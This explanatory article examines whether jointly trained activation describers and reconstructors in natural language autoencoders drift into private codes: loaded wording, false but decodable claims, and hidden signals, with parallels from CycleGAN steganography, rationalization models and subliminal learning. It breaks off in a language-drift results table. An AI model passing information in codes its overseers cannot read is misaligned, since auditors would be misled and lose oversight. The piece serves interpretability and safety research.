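# Can Jointly Trained Activation Describers and Reconstructors Drift into Private Codes?

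## The describer, the reconstructor and what would count as a private code

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models that turns the internal state of a third model, the target model, into English and back. The describer receives a vector of numbers from inside the target model and writes a short text about it. The reconstructor receives only that text and predicts the vector. Training rewards the pair when the prediction is close to the original. Researchers read the text, hoping to learn what the target model was representing at that moment.

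The method is useful only to the extent that the text means the same thing to a human as it does to the reconstructor, and the basic training objective does not ensure this. Two models trained together for hundreds of steps could develop ways of passing information that an English reader does not see, without lowering the reconstruction score. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, describe NLAs as a common tool in audits before a model's release. They cite work on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, where descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. Such a finding depends heavily on taking the descriptions at face value.

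### Activations, and why researchers want them in plain text

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, the token's embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. *J-Space*, an explainer on the Hugging Face site, gives the usual account, in which each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, and every block in the stack adds an update to it. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the state of this vector at one layer and one token, and it usually holds several thousand numbers.

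An activation is a list of several thousand numbers that nobody can read directly, and the older tools for interpreting it each leave work to the user. A linear probe is a simple classifier on activations that answers one question, which the researcher has to think of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, and someone then has to work out what each direction stands for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates its new method by arguing that the earlier tools produce complex objects that only trained researchers can interpret, while anyone can read a paragraph.

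Free text can also reveal things that no one thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that the eventual language appeared repeatedly in the descriptions well before the reply began. This led them to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. It is hard to think of a yes-or-no question that would have led them to this data.

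The describer can't be trained on correct descriptions of activations, because no one knows what those descriptions are. The round trip through text avoids the need for them by having a second model try to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If it succeeds, the description must have carried a good deal of information about the activation.

Several people arrived at the idea independently. In 2023, Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt proposed a similar architecture called the Consistency Lens. Slava Chalnev built a working pair for the open model Qwen3-8B and reported early results in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev took the name from machine translation, where a sentence translated into another language and back should come out roughly unchanged. The Anthropic paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, published in May 2026, applied the method to production Claude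 models. It calls the describer an activation verbalizer and the reconstructor an activation reconstructor, which later papers abbreviate to AV and AR.

### One training step

The describer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model. They first go through a warm start, a round of supervised training on another model's summaries, which gets the describer writing coherent English. Joint training then repeats the following step many times; Bazzani and Mossing ran 500 iterations on Qwen3-8B with a batch size of 256.

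The step begins when the frozen target model processes a passage of ordinary text. The training code records the activation $h$ at a chosen layer $l$ and scales it to length 1. In the Claude models, this layer was two-thirds of the way through the network.

The describer then receives a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation of a vector and contains one placeholder token. The code replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation, multiplied by a large constant, so that the vector enters the network where a word normally would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guess that a large vector passes through the describer's early layers without much disturbance until it reaches the depth where the weights can use it. The describer then samples a description $z$ token by token, in four or five short snippets. It receives only the prompt and the activation, not the passage or the target model's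 reply.

The reconstructor is a copy of the target model cut off after layer $l$. It reads the description inside its own fixed prompt and produces an internal state at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that this state comes from a model reading a description in a prompt, whereas $h$ came from a model reading the original passage, and that the two kinds of vector lie in different regions of the same space. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) moves the state into the region where $h$ lies, which gives the reconstruction $\hat h = AR(z)$.

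The loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2$$

The average is over activations from the corpus and the descriptions the describer samples for them. Both models are trained to lower this average, but in different ways.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. It takes a description as input, and gradient descent adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the target activation. The describer cannot learn this way, because its weights affect the loss only through the words it samples, and gradients cannot pass through that discrete sampling step. Instead, it learns by reinforcement learning. It samples descriptions, receives the negative reconstruction error as a reward, and becomes more likely to produce descriptions that score well.

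For open models, the usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, eight in Bazzani and Mossing's runs and four in Chalnev's. Each description's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the reward is the negative of the squared error, and four descriptions lead to errors of 0.20, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40, the mean error is 0.30 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the best description more probable and the worst less probable, and changes the probabilities of the middle two very little. Because GRPO compares descriptions within a group, it doesn't need the separate value model that many other reinforcement learning methods need.

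The advantage applies to the whole description. If the winning description contains both an apt remark about the topic and an odd conjunction, both become more probable, and which of them helped becomes clear only after many repetitions.

In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make two changes to the describer's reward. They use the negative logarithm of the error, which they do not consider strictly necessary, and they add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the describer's word probabilities move away from those it gave after the warm start. The two updates run in parallel on each batch, and no gradient passes from the reconstructor into the describer. The reconstructor is therefore a fixed scorer within each step, but it changes over many steps because it keeps training on the describer's latest texts while the describer keeps training on the reconstructor's latest scores.

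### How much survives the trip

Researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation, and the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that ignores the description and always outputs that average. An FVE of 0 means that using the descriptions gives no improvement over always outputting the average, and an FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

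In a toy example, the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it, so the denominator is 0.5. Suppose the reconstructor returns (0.96, 0.28) for the first activation and (0.6, 0.8) for the second. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, with a mean of 0.24, so the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.5 = 0.52. The first reconstruction is nearly exact, but the second is only slightly better than guessing the average. A high FVE for a describer and reconstructor pair therefore doesn't guarantee that any single description leads to an accurate reconstruction.

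For the pairs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, the warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The describer's text is under 500 tokens long. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain requires multiplying the total number of steps by about the same factor. On Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on two machines with eight H100 processors each.

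These figures are not always comparable across projects. According to the model card of *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, a pair for a newer Gemma model, the same reconstructions would score about ten points higher with a different baseline. Chalnev reports a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with descriptions of 128 tokens, which can't be converted to an FVE without knowing the error of the lazy guess. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.8 means a squared error of 0.4. If the activations average to zero, the lazy guess has an error of 1 and the FVE is 0.6. If they share a strong common direction that lowers the lazy guess's error to 0.5, the same cosine gives an FVE of only 0.2.

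Whatever the baseline, FVE compares vectors with vectors, so it doesn't measure whether the description is true or even in English.

### Three forms a private code could take

A private code is any regularity in the descriptions that the reconstructor uses but a human reading for the plain meaning would miss. This definition is broader than a cipher in the everyday sense, and it covers cases that look very different on the page. Suppose the target model is processing a cooking blog and has just read the words "whisk the eggs until". A good description might be "Cooking instructions in a chatty tone. A word for texture, such as fluffy, probably comes next."

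The crudest code is garbled text. The describer might write "whisk whisk til ;; ovo tone-tone fluff 4 4", and the reconstructor might have learned that a doubled word marks an instruction and that a pair of fours marks the end of a clause. A reader learns almost nothing from this text but can tell that they are missing its meaning. Garbling is the form that has certainly occurred. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while FVE kept rising.

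Loaded wording is harder to spot, because the description is fluent and true, and the extra information is in choices that don't affect its meaning. Suppose the pair has come to mention tone before subject when the blog post opened with a personal anecdote, and subject first otherwise. "A chatty tone, in cooking instructions" and "Cooking instructions, in a chatty tone" mean the same thing to a human, but the reconstructor can tell from the order whether the post opened with an anecdote. Five snippets can be arranged in 120 different orders, which can carry nearly seven bits of information, and the choice of synonyms can add more. A human reader would believe nothing false, but would miss this information without knowing it was there.

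In the remaining form, the claims themselves are false, and the reconstructor decodes them by convention. Suppose the passage is about eggs, but the describer writes, "Safety instructions for welders. A word for temperature probably comes next." If it reliably writes about welders when given passages about eggs, the reconstructor can learn to treat welders as meaning eggs. The reconstruction is then as good as if the description had been right, but the reader believes something false about the target model. Rephrasing the first sentence as "guidance on welding without injury" would not expose the code, because the convention depends on the sentence's meaning and the new wording decodes just as well.

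Šekrst and Geld give the general argument behind this case. Successful reconstruction shows that a description holds enough information to pick out an activation, but the description can still explain that activation wrongly. *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports a pair that reached an FVE of 0.68 even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Its descriptions tended to get the last word of the passage right, however, which may account for much of that score.

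Researchers often call all of this steganography, which means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The term has two drawbacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use it in one place for uninterpretable strings of tokens and in another for information beyond the overt meaning of readable text, and a remedy for one may not fix the other. The term also suggests that someone intends to hide something.

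A private code can develop without either model representing a human reader or wishing to deceive one. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats NLA training as a referential game, a set-up that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees something and sends a signal, a listener acts on the signal, and both do well if the action fits what the speaker saw. Lewis's point was that a signal gets its meaning only from the convention the two players settle into. An NLA starts with English as its convention, and small accidents can add to it. Perhaps the describer happens to mention tone first slightly more often when an anecdote is present. The reconstructor, trained by regression, will learn this correlation, as it learns any feature that helps to predict the target. Descriptions that follow the habit then score a little better than other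 descriptions of the same activation, and GRPO makes the habit stronger.

### Confabulation, copying and guesswork

Descriptions go wrong in other ways too, and a person who has caught a false or useless one has not thereby caught a code.

A confabulation is a claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. In one of Chalnev's examples, the target model was reading a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, and the describer wrote that Sarah was giving away marbles. This might be simple gap-filling, where the activation held something like "a female character hands over some countable objects" and the describer supplied a common name and a common toy. In that case another woman's name would have served the reconstructor as well, and a human who reads for the gist would learn what the reconstructor does. But if "Sarah" appeared mainly in descriptions of stories about apples,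 and the reconstructor relied on that, the same sentence would be part of a private code. A confabulation can therefore also be part of a private code, but only if the reconstructor gets something from it that a human reader does not.

Neither reading the descriptions nor getting a high matching score can settle which it is. Chalnev took 1,000 activations, described each one, rebuilt it from the text and looked for the original nearest to the reconstruction. The match was correct 95.7% of the time, with the same describer that described apples as marbles. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the cycle works, not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

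Copying is a different problem. The easiest way to put the reconstructor into the target model's state is to give it the text that the target model was reading, which works very well because the reconstructor is a modified copy of the target model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this input inversion. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls it text inversion and describes it as the usual objection to any method that reads activations in natural language. A copied sentence is not a private code, because it means what it appears to mean, but an auditor who has the transcript learns nothing new from it. Descriptions from the Claude pairs sometimes quote whole sentences from the context. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that complete copying was impossible in their training, because the passages were longer than the roughly 500 tokens available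 for a description. However, a two-line prompt given to the trained describer would fit within that limit.

Finally, the describer is a full language model and can do its own reasoning. Chalnev worries that if the describer can identify the problem from an activation taken mid-calculation, it may solve the problem while writing and report an intermediate result that the target model had not reached. The description would then misinform the reader about what the activation contained, even though it is in plain English, has no hidden meaning in its wording and may be arithmetically correct.

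## Why the training reward can favour a private code

The reconstruction loss scores a description only by the vector that the reconstructor produces from it. Two descriptions that lead to the same vector earn the same reward, even if one is a clear English paragraph and the other is a row of semicolons. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, "or even to bear any semantic relation" to the activation.

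Suppose we reversibly scramble a trained pair's vocabulary, replacing every word with another, so that "egg" becomes "welder" and "whisk" becomes "Tuesday". The describer writes in the scrambled vocabulary, and the reconstructor has the key. Every reconstruction is the same as before, so the loss and the FVE don't change, but people can no longer understand the descriptions. English is one of an astronomical number of vocabularies that score equally well. If a pair keeps writing in English, the cause must be something other than the loss, such as the weights the two models start with, the route that training takes, or an added penalty.

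### What the reward responds to

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, worked out how well the best possible reconstructor could do with a given text. When activations and reconstructions both have length 1, the lowest expected error after reading a description $z$ is

$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mu(z)\rVert, \qquad \mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$$

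Here $\mu(z)$ is the average of all the activations for which the describer writes $z$. If these activations form a tight cluster, their average has a length near 1 and the error is near 0. If they point in all directions, the average shrinks towards zero and the error approaches 2. The meaning of the words affects the error only by influencing which activations the describer uses them for.

Lek and colleagues give an example in which an informative description earns no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, so the expected error is still 2, the same as with no description. Now suppose the describer has an arbitrary habit of writing "hound" for right and up and "dog" for left and down. Each word also rules out half of the possibilities, but the average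 of the two remaining directions has a length of about 0.71, so the expected error falls to 0.59 and the describer earns a large reward.

Training pushes towards a private code because a description has limited room. Loaded wording fits more information into the same paragraph, and a reconstructor that has learned the convention makes a smaller error, so the reward favours a description with loaded wording over an otherwise identical one without it. If the loss were indifferent between English and other vocabularies, a private code would be possible, but training would not push towards one.

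False statements can also earn reward. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) points out that the objective gives the same reward to a true claim and a false one if both lead to the same reconstruction.

### A toy case: "hound" and "dog"

Suppose the target model is reading passages about a dog. The describer writes "hound" in a fifth of its descriptions of these passages and "dog" in the rest, and an English reader takes the two words to mean the same thing. Let $a$ be one component of the activation that is +1 or −1 equally often and tracks something unrelated to the choice of word, such as whether the passage is in the past tense. At first the word gives no information about $a$, so the reconstructor's best guess is 0 and its squared error on this component is 1.

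Now suppose that, by chance, the describer writes "hound" 22% of the time when $a$ is positive and 18% when it is negative. The average value of $a$ is then (22 − 18)/(22 + 18) = 0.1 among descriptions that contain "hound", and (78 − 82)/(78 + 82) = −0.025 among those that contain "dog". Regression with a squared error converges on averages like these, so they become the reconstructor's guesses. Its error falls only slightly, from 1 to 0.9975.

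The effect on the describer's reward is much larger. When $a$ is +1, "hound" gives an error of (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and "dog" gives (1 + 0.025)² = 1.05. GRPO compares descriptions of the same activation, so it makes "hound" more probable for such activations. When $a$ is −1, the errors are 1.21 and 0.95, and GRPO makes "hound" less probable. The gap between 22% and 18% therefore widens, which moves the two averages further apart and increases the difference in rewards in the next round.

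| "Hound" when $a$ = +1 | "Hound" when $a$ = −1 | Guess after "hound" | Guess after "dog" | Average error on $a$ | Error saved by writing "hound" when $a$ = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 22% | 18% | 0.10 | −0.025 | 0.9975 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.50 | −0.125 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 40% | 0% | 1.00 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1.56 |

For simplicity, the table keeps "hound" at a fifth of all cases in every row, so someone who counted words during the run would notice no change. Training could continue until the describer always wrote "hound" for positive values and "dog" for negative ones, which would reduce the error on $a$ to zero. If chance had first tied "hound" to negative values, the pair would have settled on the opposite convention.

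Noise slows this down a great deal. If four descriptions of an activation with positive $a$ differed only in that one said "hound", GRPO's division by the standard deviation would give that one an advantage of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6, however small the difference in error. But real descriptions differ in dozens of ways at once. Suppose that $a$ is one of 500 equally important components, and that the errors of different descriptions of one activation have a standard deviation of 5% of the total variance. At the 22% stage, writing "hound" reduces the error by 0.24/500 of the total variance, which is about a hundredth of that standard deviation. An effect that small would stand out only after tens of thousands of descriptions of dogs.

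In a short run, a rare synonym will not get that many trials, but a choice that comes up in every description will, such as which snippet goes first or how the text opens. If a code does form this way, these common features seem more likely to carry it and are probably the better place to start looking.

### How much information a code would have to carry

The toy code conveys at most one bit, the information in a single fair yes-or-no choice. Information theory gives a rough idea of how many bits a description needs in total. To convey a normally distributed (Gaussian) quantity of variance $\sigma^2$ with a mean squared error of $D$ takes at least $\tfrac12\log_2(\sigma^2/D)$ bits. If an activation consists of $k$ independent directions of equal variance, then $D/\sigma^2$ is the unexplained fraction, 1 − FVE, and the total is

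$$R = \frac{k}{2}\,\log_2\frac{1}{1-\mathrm{FVE}}$$

The Gemma-3-27B pair that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained went from an FVE of 0.38 to 0.71. With $k$ = 500, the formula gives about 172 bits at the start and 446 at the end. The gain of about 274 bits is slightly more than half a bit per token over 500 tokens. One free choice between two equally good wordings at every other token would supply 250 bits, nearly the whole gain.

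This is only an illustration, since $k$ = 500 is an assumed value. The result is proportional to $k$, so 100 directions would need 55 extra bits and 2,000 would need about 1,100. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the requirement. However, the formula describes an ideal code that handles many activations together, and a describer working on one at a time would need more bits. The estimate shows that a private code would fit into the available text, but it is not evidence that one has formed. Plain statements also carry information, and the describer could supply all 274 bits by making more remarks about the passage and making them more specific.

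The formula does show how visible a code of a given size would be. The order of five snippets can carry nearly seven bits. Adding that much information to the Gemma pair's final descriptions would raise FVE by about half a percentage point, which is easy to miss. A code that accounted for most of the gain from joint training would have to affect the wording of nearly every sentence. A KL penalty separately limits how much information the wording can carry.

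### What works against a code

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what the describer actually writes during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample descriptions at temperature 1, so each word appears with the probability the model gives it. If a describer fresh from its warm start would produce a certain odd string once in a million descriptions, a run like Bazzani and Mossing's, with 500 batches of 256, will most likely never contain it. The pair therefore has to reach a cipher in small steps, each of which raises the reward or at least doesn't lower it by much.

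The ordinary meanings of words block many of these steps. After the warm start, both models have learned English and, roughly, how descriptions relate to activations. The first time the describer writes about welders when the passage is about eggs, the reconstructor returns a vector suited to welding, the error is large, and training makes that description less probable. The reconstructor could only learn that "welders" means eggs from repeated examples, and training removes those almost as soon as they appear. Writing "hound" for "dog" adds very little error by comparison. If this reasoning is right, a pair that starts in good English should drift first into loaded wording. False claims should start to work as code mainly where the describer would have been guessing anyway, for example when it supplies a name.

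The garbled runs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw are consistent with this explanation. Without the warm start, the describer had never processed an activation in place of a word. It wrote nonsense from the beginning, so its output had no ordinary meaning for training to preserve.

None of this pulls the text back towards English once it has begun to drift. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think enough optimization would likely lead their method to develop a hidden code, although they did not see this in their own runs. Dingeto did see it, in small synthetic worlds where the correct description of every activation is known. All five pairs that had standard training came to rely on false wording, even though their warm start used correct descriptions. In one case, the false wording described a detail that the target model had not yet read. The activation could not have contained that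 detail, so the pair was using that part of the sentence only to pass other information. These descriptions came from fixed templates with a few slots to fill, which probably made it much easier to try every wording than it would be in free prose.

### The same incentive in earlier systems

Jointly trained pairs of models that exchange messages in words have repeatedly drifted away from ordinary language. The same incentive to drift exists in systems that do not converse, as long as one model writes something, another reads it, and both are rewarded with the same score.

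Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found such a code in images. CycleGAN trains one network to turn aerial photographs into street maps and another to turn maps into photographs. The maps have to look real to a discriminator, another network that learns to tell generated maps from genuine ones. Converting a photograph to a map and back must also return the original photograph, which is the same kind of requirement as an NLA's reconstruction loss. Chu and colleagues trained the system for 500 passes over about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, then gave it new photographs. One included a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the reconstructed photograph had every dot in the right place.

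The map held the information in variations too faint to see. When Chu and colleagues amplified the local contrast, they found fine texture throughout areas that had looked empty. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 damaged the reconstruction almost as much as any larger amount did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Noise that varied smoothly between neighbouring pixels did little harm. The reconstruction therefore depended mostly on the faint texture and much less on the visible roads and blocks.

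Chu and colleagues trace this to a mismatch between the two kinds of image. Many different photographs correspond to the same map, so a map without hidden signals cannot determine the colour of a roof or the position of a tree, yet the loss penalises errors in both. An NLA has a similar mismatch between several thousand numbers and a paragraph of text. Chu and colleagues also looked for the smallest change to an arbitrary map that would make the second network produce a chosen photograph. That change became smaller as training went on, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to hidden signals while the first was learning to produce them.

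The obvious weakness of the analogy with CycleGAN is that words can't change by tiny amounts, as pixels can. Also, no gradient passes from the reconstructor to the describer, whereas in CycleGAN gradients flow from the second network through every pixel into the first.

A system that selects words is closer in this respect. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that are supposed to explain their predictions. A generator picks a few words from a review, a predictor receives only those words and predicts whether the review is positive, and both succeed if the prediction is right. The selected words serve as the explanation. The choice of words is discrete, and the generator learns by policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO.

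Yu and colleagues observe that the generator and predictor could converge on a code in which the generator selects the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The predictor would then classify every review correctly from words that explain nothing. A subtler code seems to have emerged when they trained an existing system on reviews of the appearance of beers. The system tended to select colour words, which nearly every such review contains. In one favourable review, it selected "dark-brown/black color" but not the mentions of a huge head and thick lacing. Yu and colleagues suspect that the generator used some colours to signal a positive review and others to signal a negative one. The system was 76.4% accurate on new reviews, compared with 82.3% for a model that read the full text, and they take this gap as a sign that the code was fitted to the training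 reviews.

The colour code is inferred from examples, but another experiment in the same paper gives firmer evidence. It used a generator that first predicts the verdict from the whole review and then uses that prediction to select words, so it has a clear verdict to pass to the predictor. On reviews where people had marked the relevant passages, and with 10% of the words selected, accuracy rose from 82.05% to 87.10%, but the explanation got worse, as the share of selected words that fell within the marked passages dropped from 86.14% to 68.37%. On the shorter reviews of appearance alone, the predictor reached 87.0% accuracy with the same kind of generator, and a separate model that read only the words left out reached 85.8%, so the words that justified the verdict were mostly still in the part the generator had discarded.

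To fix this, Yu and colleagues added a third model that tries to predict the verdict from the discarded words, and they rewarded the generator for making it fail. Accuracy on the short reviews then fell slightly to 85.3%, while the accuracy obtainable from the discarded words fell to 73.6%.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, tested an extreme case of the same kind of system. They used L2X, a published method in which a selector marks the important parts of an input and a jointly trained predictor classifies the input from those parts alone. When the selector could choose only one pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, the predictor still identified the digit 96.0% of the time. The selector can convey the digit through the pixel's position, even though the pixel's value contains almost no information about it. With 784 positions available for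 ten digits, the selector can itself recognize the digit and choose a position that the two models have come to associate with it.

To confirm this, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent evaluator on randomly chosen sets of pixels, so it learned what the pixels indicate but could not learn how the selector chose them. Given the pixel L2X chose, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. On chest X-rays showing either an enlarged or a normal heart, the predictor was right 75.0% of the time and the evaluator 54.0%.

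They also prove that even perfect optimization leads to the code if the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and the training objective penalizes every additional feature. Under these conditions, the best solution selects at most one feature per input. Their own method trains the predictor separately on random selections. On the digits, its own predictor scored slightly lower, at 93.8%, but the independent evaluator still reached 86.7%. Two radiologists who compared four methods on 50 X-rays ranked this method's explanations first almost every time and L2X's last on average.

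A code should be easier to develop in these systems than in an NLA. Communicating a verdict on a beer takes one bit and a digit just over three, whereas noticeably changing FVE takes many more. The words of an NLA's description also have established meanings that training must overcome, while selected pixels and word positions do not. Still, the results show that constraining how a message looks is not enough to prevent a code, and that a writer can find one even if it learns only from sampled, discrete choices.

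### Whether shared starting weights make hidden transmission easier

Unlike most of these earlier pairs, the describer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model. In *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev attributes the strong tendency to copy the passage to this shared origin. Two copies of one network might also share associations that no human has, which could make it easier for a private code to form.

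The best-known evidence that related models can exchange hidden information is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A teacher model is instructed to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every response that contains anything other than numbers and separators. A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining responses, without the instruction about cats. In some cases, the student then names cats as its favourite animal much more often than it did before training.

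According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. A short calculation shows why that could matter. Let both start from the same weights, and let the teacher's training shift its weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. A gradient step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's original shift is

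$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^\top J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

To a first approximation, then, the student never moves away from the teacher's shift, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, its $J$ is a different matrix and the guarantee no longer holds. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a small version of the effect. A teacher network learns to classify digits and also has extra outputs that nobody trains. A student with the same starting weights learns to copy only those extra outputs, on images of pure noise, and can still acquire some of the teacher's skill with digits.

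More recent work shows that shared weights help but are not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used lists of numbers to pass animal preferences from one small open model to another, and varied what teacher and student had in common. In the Pythia family, 97% of the students that shared everything with their teacher ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among those was 35.3 percentage points. When teacher and student had the same starting weights but had seen their training data in a different order, the figures were 47% and 6.0 points. When both the weights and the order differed, they were 19% and 0.8 points, which is small but far more than chance would produce. However, when the student learned from the teacher's full word probabilities, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

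Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be very simple. They replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers, drawing each number as often as the teacher had used it to begin a list, so that order and context carried no information. In Pythia, between 40% and 92% of the effect survived. A slight bias in how often a writer uses interchangeable symbols was enough to carry the signal, and the "hound" code begins with the same kind of bias. In another model family, OLMo, only 5% to 36% of the effect survived, so what carries the signal varies from model to model.

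Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when these matrices were of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the model's weights. It also depended on context. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, against a baseline of 8.9%. However, Tang and colleagues obtained transfer when training all the weights, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) cites a result by Lawrence Feng in which the effect appeared at every LoRA size with a suitable learning rate and amount of data. The title of Nief and colleagues' paper therefore looks too strong, but the effect may still be fragile in the models they tested.

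Subliminal learning is an imperfect guide to NLAs. Its student learns to imitate the teacher's text, while the reconstructor reads descriptions and predicts a vector, so the calculation above does not apply to the reconstructor. Shared weights could still matter at the first step of the toy case, where chance supplied the initial link between "hound" and a component of the activation. In a real pair, the activation enters the describer as if it were a word and may influence its choice of synonyms in ways specific to that network. The reconstructor, a copy of the same network, may respond to those synonyms in a matching way. The code would then start from an existing correlation, and training would have less noise to overcome.

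That is a conjecture, which could be tested by comparing reconstructors built from the same model with ones built from an unrelated model. Chalnev planned a similar change, replacing the reconstructor with a separate generative model of activations. He was unsure whether it would help, because that model would also need a way to take in text and might reintroduce the same problem.

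## What happened to human language in earlier jointly trained pairs

For years before anyone built an NLA, researchers trained pairs of models to exchange messages and checked what happened to the language. This field, emergent communication, studies agents (usually small neural networks) that learn to communicate because it helps them complete a shared task. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) reviews the field, including the referential games to which Denamganaï compared NLA training. In these games, the listener often only has to pick the speaker's target out of several candidates. In the generative version, the listener must produce something from the message, such as a reconstruction of the target. NLA training is a generative game in which the target is an activation.

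Agents that start from random weights don't develop English, because nothing in their training favors it. Experiments that start with agents that already write English, then reward them only for joint success, are more relevant to NLAs. Two papers, from 2019 and 2020, measured in detail which parts of the language survived this training. Their networks were tiny by current standards, so the results show what happened in those systems but don't reliably predict what larger ones will do.

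### A translation game with English in the middle

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) built a game in which the speaker translates a French sentence into English and the listener translates that English into German. The pair succeeds if the German is correct. The sentences were captions of about 30,000 photographs, each of which also had an English caption. The game did not need the English captions, so Lee and colleagues could use them to check how far the speaker's messages had moved from proper English.

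Both agents first learned to translate by training on TED talk transcripts, which served the same purpose as an NLA's warm start. Joint training then divided the work much as NLA training does. The listener learned by ordinary supervision, with the speaker's message as input and the correct German sentence as the target. The speaker learned by REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, and its reward was the log probability that the listener gave to the correct German. Because nothing rewarded the speaker for ending its messages, it immediately began repeating the same word. Lee and colleagues had to limit each message to the length of the French sentence.

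They scored both languages with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. A falling score for the English messages indicates language drift, and the German score measures how well the pair does its task. Before joint training, the English scored 27.18 and the German 16.30. After joint training with only the German reward, the German rose to 24.51 while the English fell to 12.38.

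Most of the improvement in German did not depend on the drift. When Lee and colleagues froze the speaker and trained only the listener, the German score reached 22.37 and the English was unchanged. Training the speaker as well raised the German score by about 2 more points but lowered the English score by nearly 15.

Lee and colleagues then tried two additions to the speaker's reward. The first was the log probability of the message under a separate language model, which rewards likely English. The second, visual grounding, used a separate model that matches captions to pictures, and rewarded the speaker when the message fitted the photograph that the French caption described. The speaker never saw the photograph. The table gives the average BLEU scores over three runs, with language models trained on different texts.

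| Language model in the reward | English, no grounding | German, no grounding | English, with grounding | German, with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.38 | 24.51 | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Wikipedia articles (WikiText103) | 21.63 | 26.88 | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Image captions (MS COCO) | 25.05 | 27.66 | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| Image captions (Flickr30k) | 24.85 | 27.60 | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| All three | 23.60 | 27.67 | 24.75 | 28.08 |

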